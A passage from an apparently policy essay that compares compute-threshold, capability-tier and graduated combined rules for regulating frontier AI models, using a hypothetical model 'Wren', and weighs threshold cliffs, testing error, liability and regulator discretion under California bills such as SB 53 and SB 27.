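That costs about $1.3 million at the 2024 prices used earlier. Because of good data and new methods, Wren scores 163 on the capabilities index, 11 points below the record. It can also help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but nobody knows this yet. Wren answers every written question about the subject correctly, and a laboratory trial to determine whether it can help a novice takes five months.

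The compute rule imposes duties above 10^26 FLOP. Training Wren took less than a fiftieth of that, so the rule allows its developer to publish the weights the day training ends.

The tier rule has no compute threshold. It requires strict safeguards before release for any model that gives meaningful help with biological weapons, and leaves the developer to judge whether its model does. As with Heron, the result depends on the burden of proof, because Wren gets the safeguards only if its developer has to rule out that danger. Either way, every developer has to run the tests on all its models, including thousands of developers whose models could not help with such weapons.

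The combined rule has three steps, each with a heavier duty than the one before:

1. Any developer that trains with more than 10^24 FLOP reports the run and takes a standard general test.
2. A model that scores within 14 points of the record goes to outside testers, who look for particular dangers.
3. If the testers cannot rule a danger out, the developer must have safeguards in place before release.

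Wren passes 10^24, scores above the cut-off of 160 and cannot be cleared on biology, so it needs safeguards.

| | Compute rule | Tier rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duty for Wren's developer | None | Tests for particular dangers | A report and a general test |
| Who makes the key decision | Nobody has to | The developer | Outside testers |
| Result for Wren | Release without safeguards | Depends on the burden of proof | Safeguards before release |
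| Cost to makers of harmless models | None below 10^26 FLOP | Tests for every listed danger | A cheap test above 10^24 FLOP |
| How the next Wren could escape | It already has | Weak tests, or a lenient reading | Less compute, or a lower general score |

The combined rule does best in this example, but partly because of the numbers chosen. If the first step were set at 10^26 FLOP, Wren would never be tested, and the result would be the same as under the compute rule. Even as it stands, the rule would miss a version of Wren trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or one that was excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else. If test scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, Wren itself has about a 7 percent chance of scoring below 160.

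The first step can have a low threshold because it costs developers so little. If reporting a run and taking the general test cost $20,000, a legislature could require both of several hundred developers for the cost of imposing a $10 million duty on one. Lowering the threshold for the $10 million duty to 10^24 would also cover Wren, but would probably put its developer out of business.

### More steps, smaller cliffs

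The combined rule replaced one threshold with three, which raises the question of whether graduated designs remove cliffs or multiply them. The developer from the earlier example, for whom each extra 1 percent of compute was worth $2 million, helps to answer it. A $10 million duty at a single threshold gave that developer a reason to stop short if it had planned a model up to 5 percent above the line. Now divide the duty into n equal steps, spaced well apart. Each costs 10/n million dollars, so the range above each step in which stopping short pays is

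(10/n) ÷ 2 = 5/n percent

Dividing a duty into five steps replaces the single 5 percent range in which developers have a reason to stop short with five ranges of 1 percent each. If developers' plans are evenly spread, just as many will have a reason to stop short, but each will give up at most 1 percent of its compute instead of 5, and the total loss will fall to a fifth. This is consistent with the Gas Guzzler Tax, where automakers still adjusted their cars around small steps.

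Smaller steps also reduce the effect of testing errors. When steps are closer together than the test's margin of error, testers will often put a model on the wrong one, but usually on a neighbouring step with nearly the same duties. A regulator could also scale the duty to the probability that a model is above a threshold. On the September 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro had a 44 percent chance of being above 162 points, so its developer might owe 440 hours of outside testing instead of either nothing or 1,000. Developers could then gain from keeping the evidence vague, so the regulator would have to count missing results against them.

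These gains don't extend to duties that can't be divided. Wren's developer is either allowed to publish the weights or not. Three earlier steps don't make that last step any smaller, though they do improve the evidence for the decision.

Liability grows without a threshold, since a developer pays more when its model does more harm. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic, but the prospect of liability gives developers a reason to take care at every level of compute and capability. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of the framework it reviewed to define precisely, because the framework states a principle and leaves the workable standard for later.

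### What complexity costs

Somebody has to define and measure each extra step and hear appeals. SB 53 has the state review the law's definitions once a year. If SB 27 covers five companies, evaluators will have to verify 60 monthly reports a year, and the Office of Emergency Services will have to decide eight times a year whether to change one of its two limits. Becker has said the cost of the independent evaluation is still unsettled.

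This is more manageable with few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from nothing. That approach works for SB 27 but not for the first step of the combined rule, which would reach hundreds of developers and need a test simple enough to run without an assessor.

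Adjustable limits also give officials power over individual companies. An office that can change a compute cap every quarter can respond to new evidence far sooner than a legislature can, but it can also tighten the cap on a company that has displeased the governor or loosen it after lobbying. SB 1047 raised a milder version of this issue. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which warned that "the devil will be in the details", committee amendments to the bill would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

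Legislators can limit this discretion by writing the adjustment into the statute as a formula. A law could set the threshold each January at a tenth of the largest training run reported the year before, or lower SB 27's cap automatically as a company's total compute grows. Companies could then predict their duties, and officials would have less to bargain with. But the formula would still apply after developers found a way around it, so someone would need the power to replace it.
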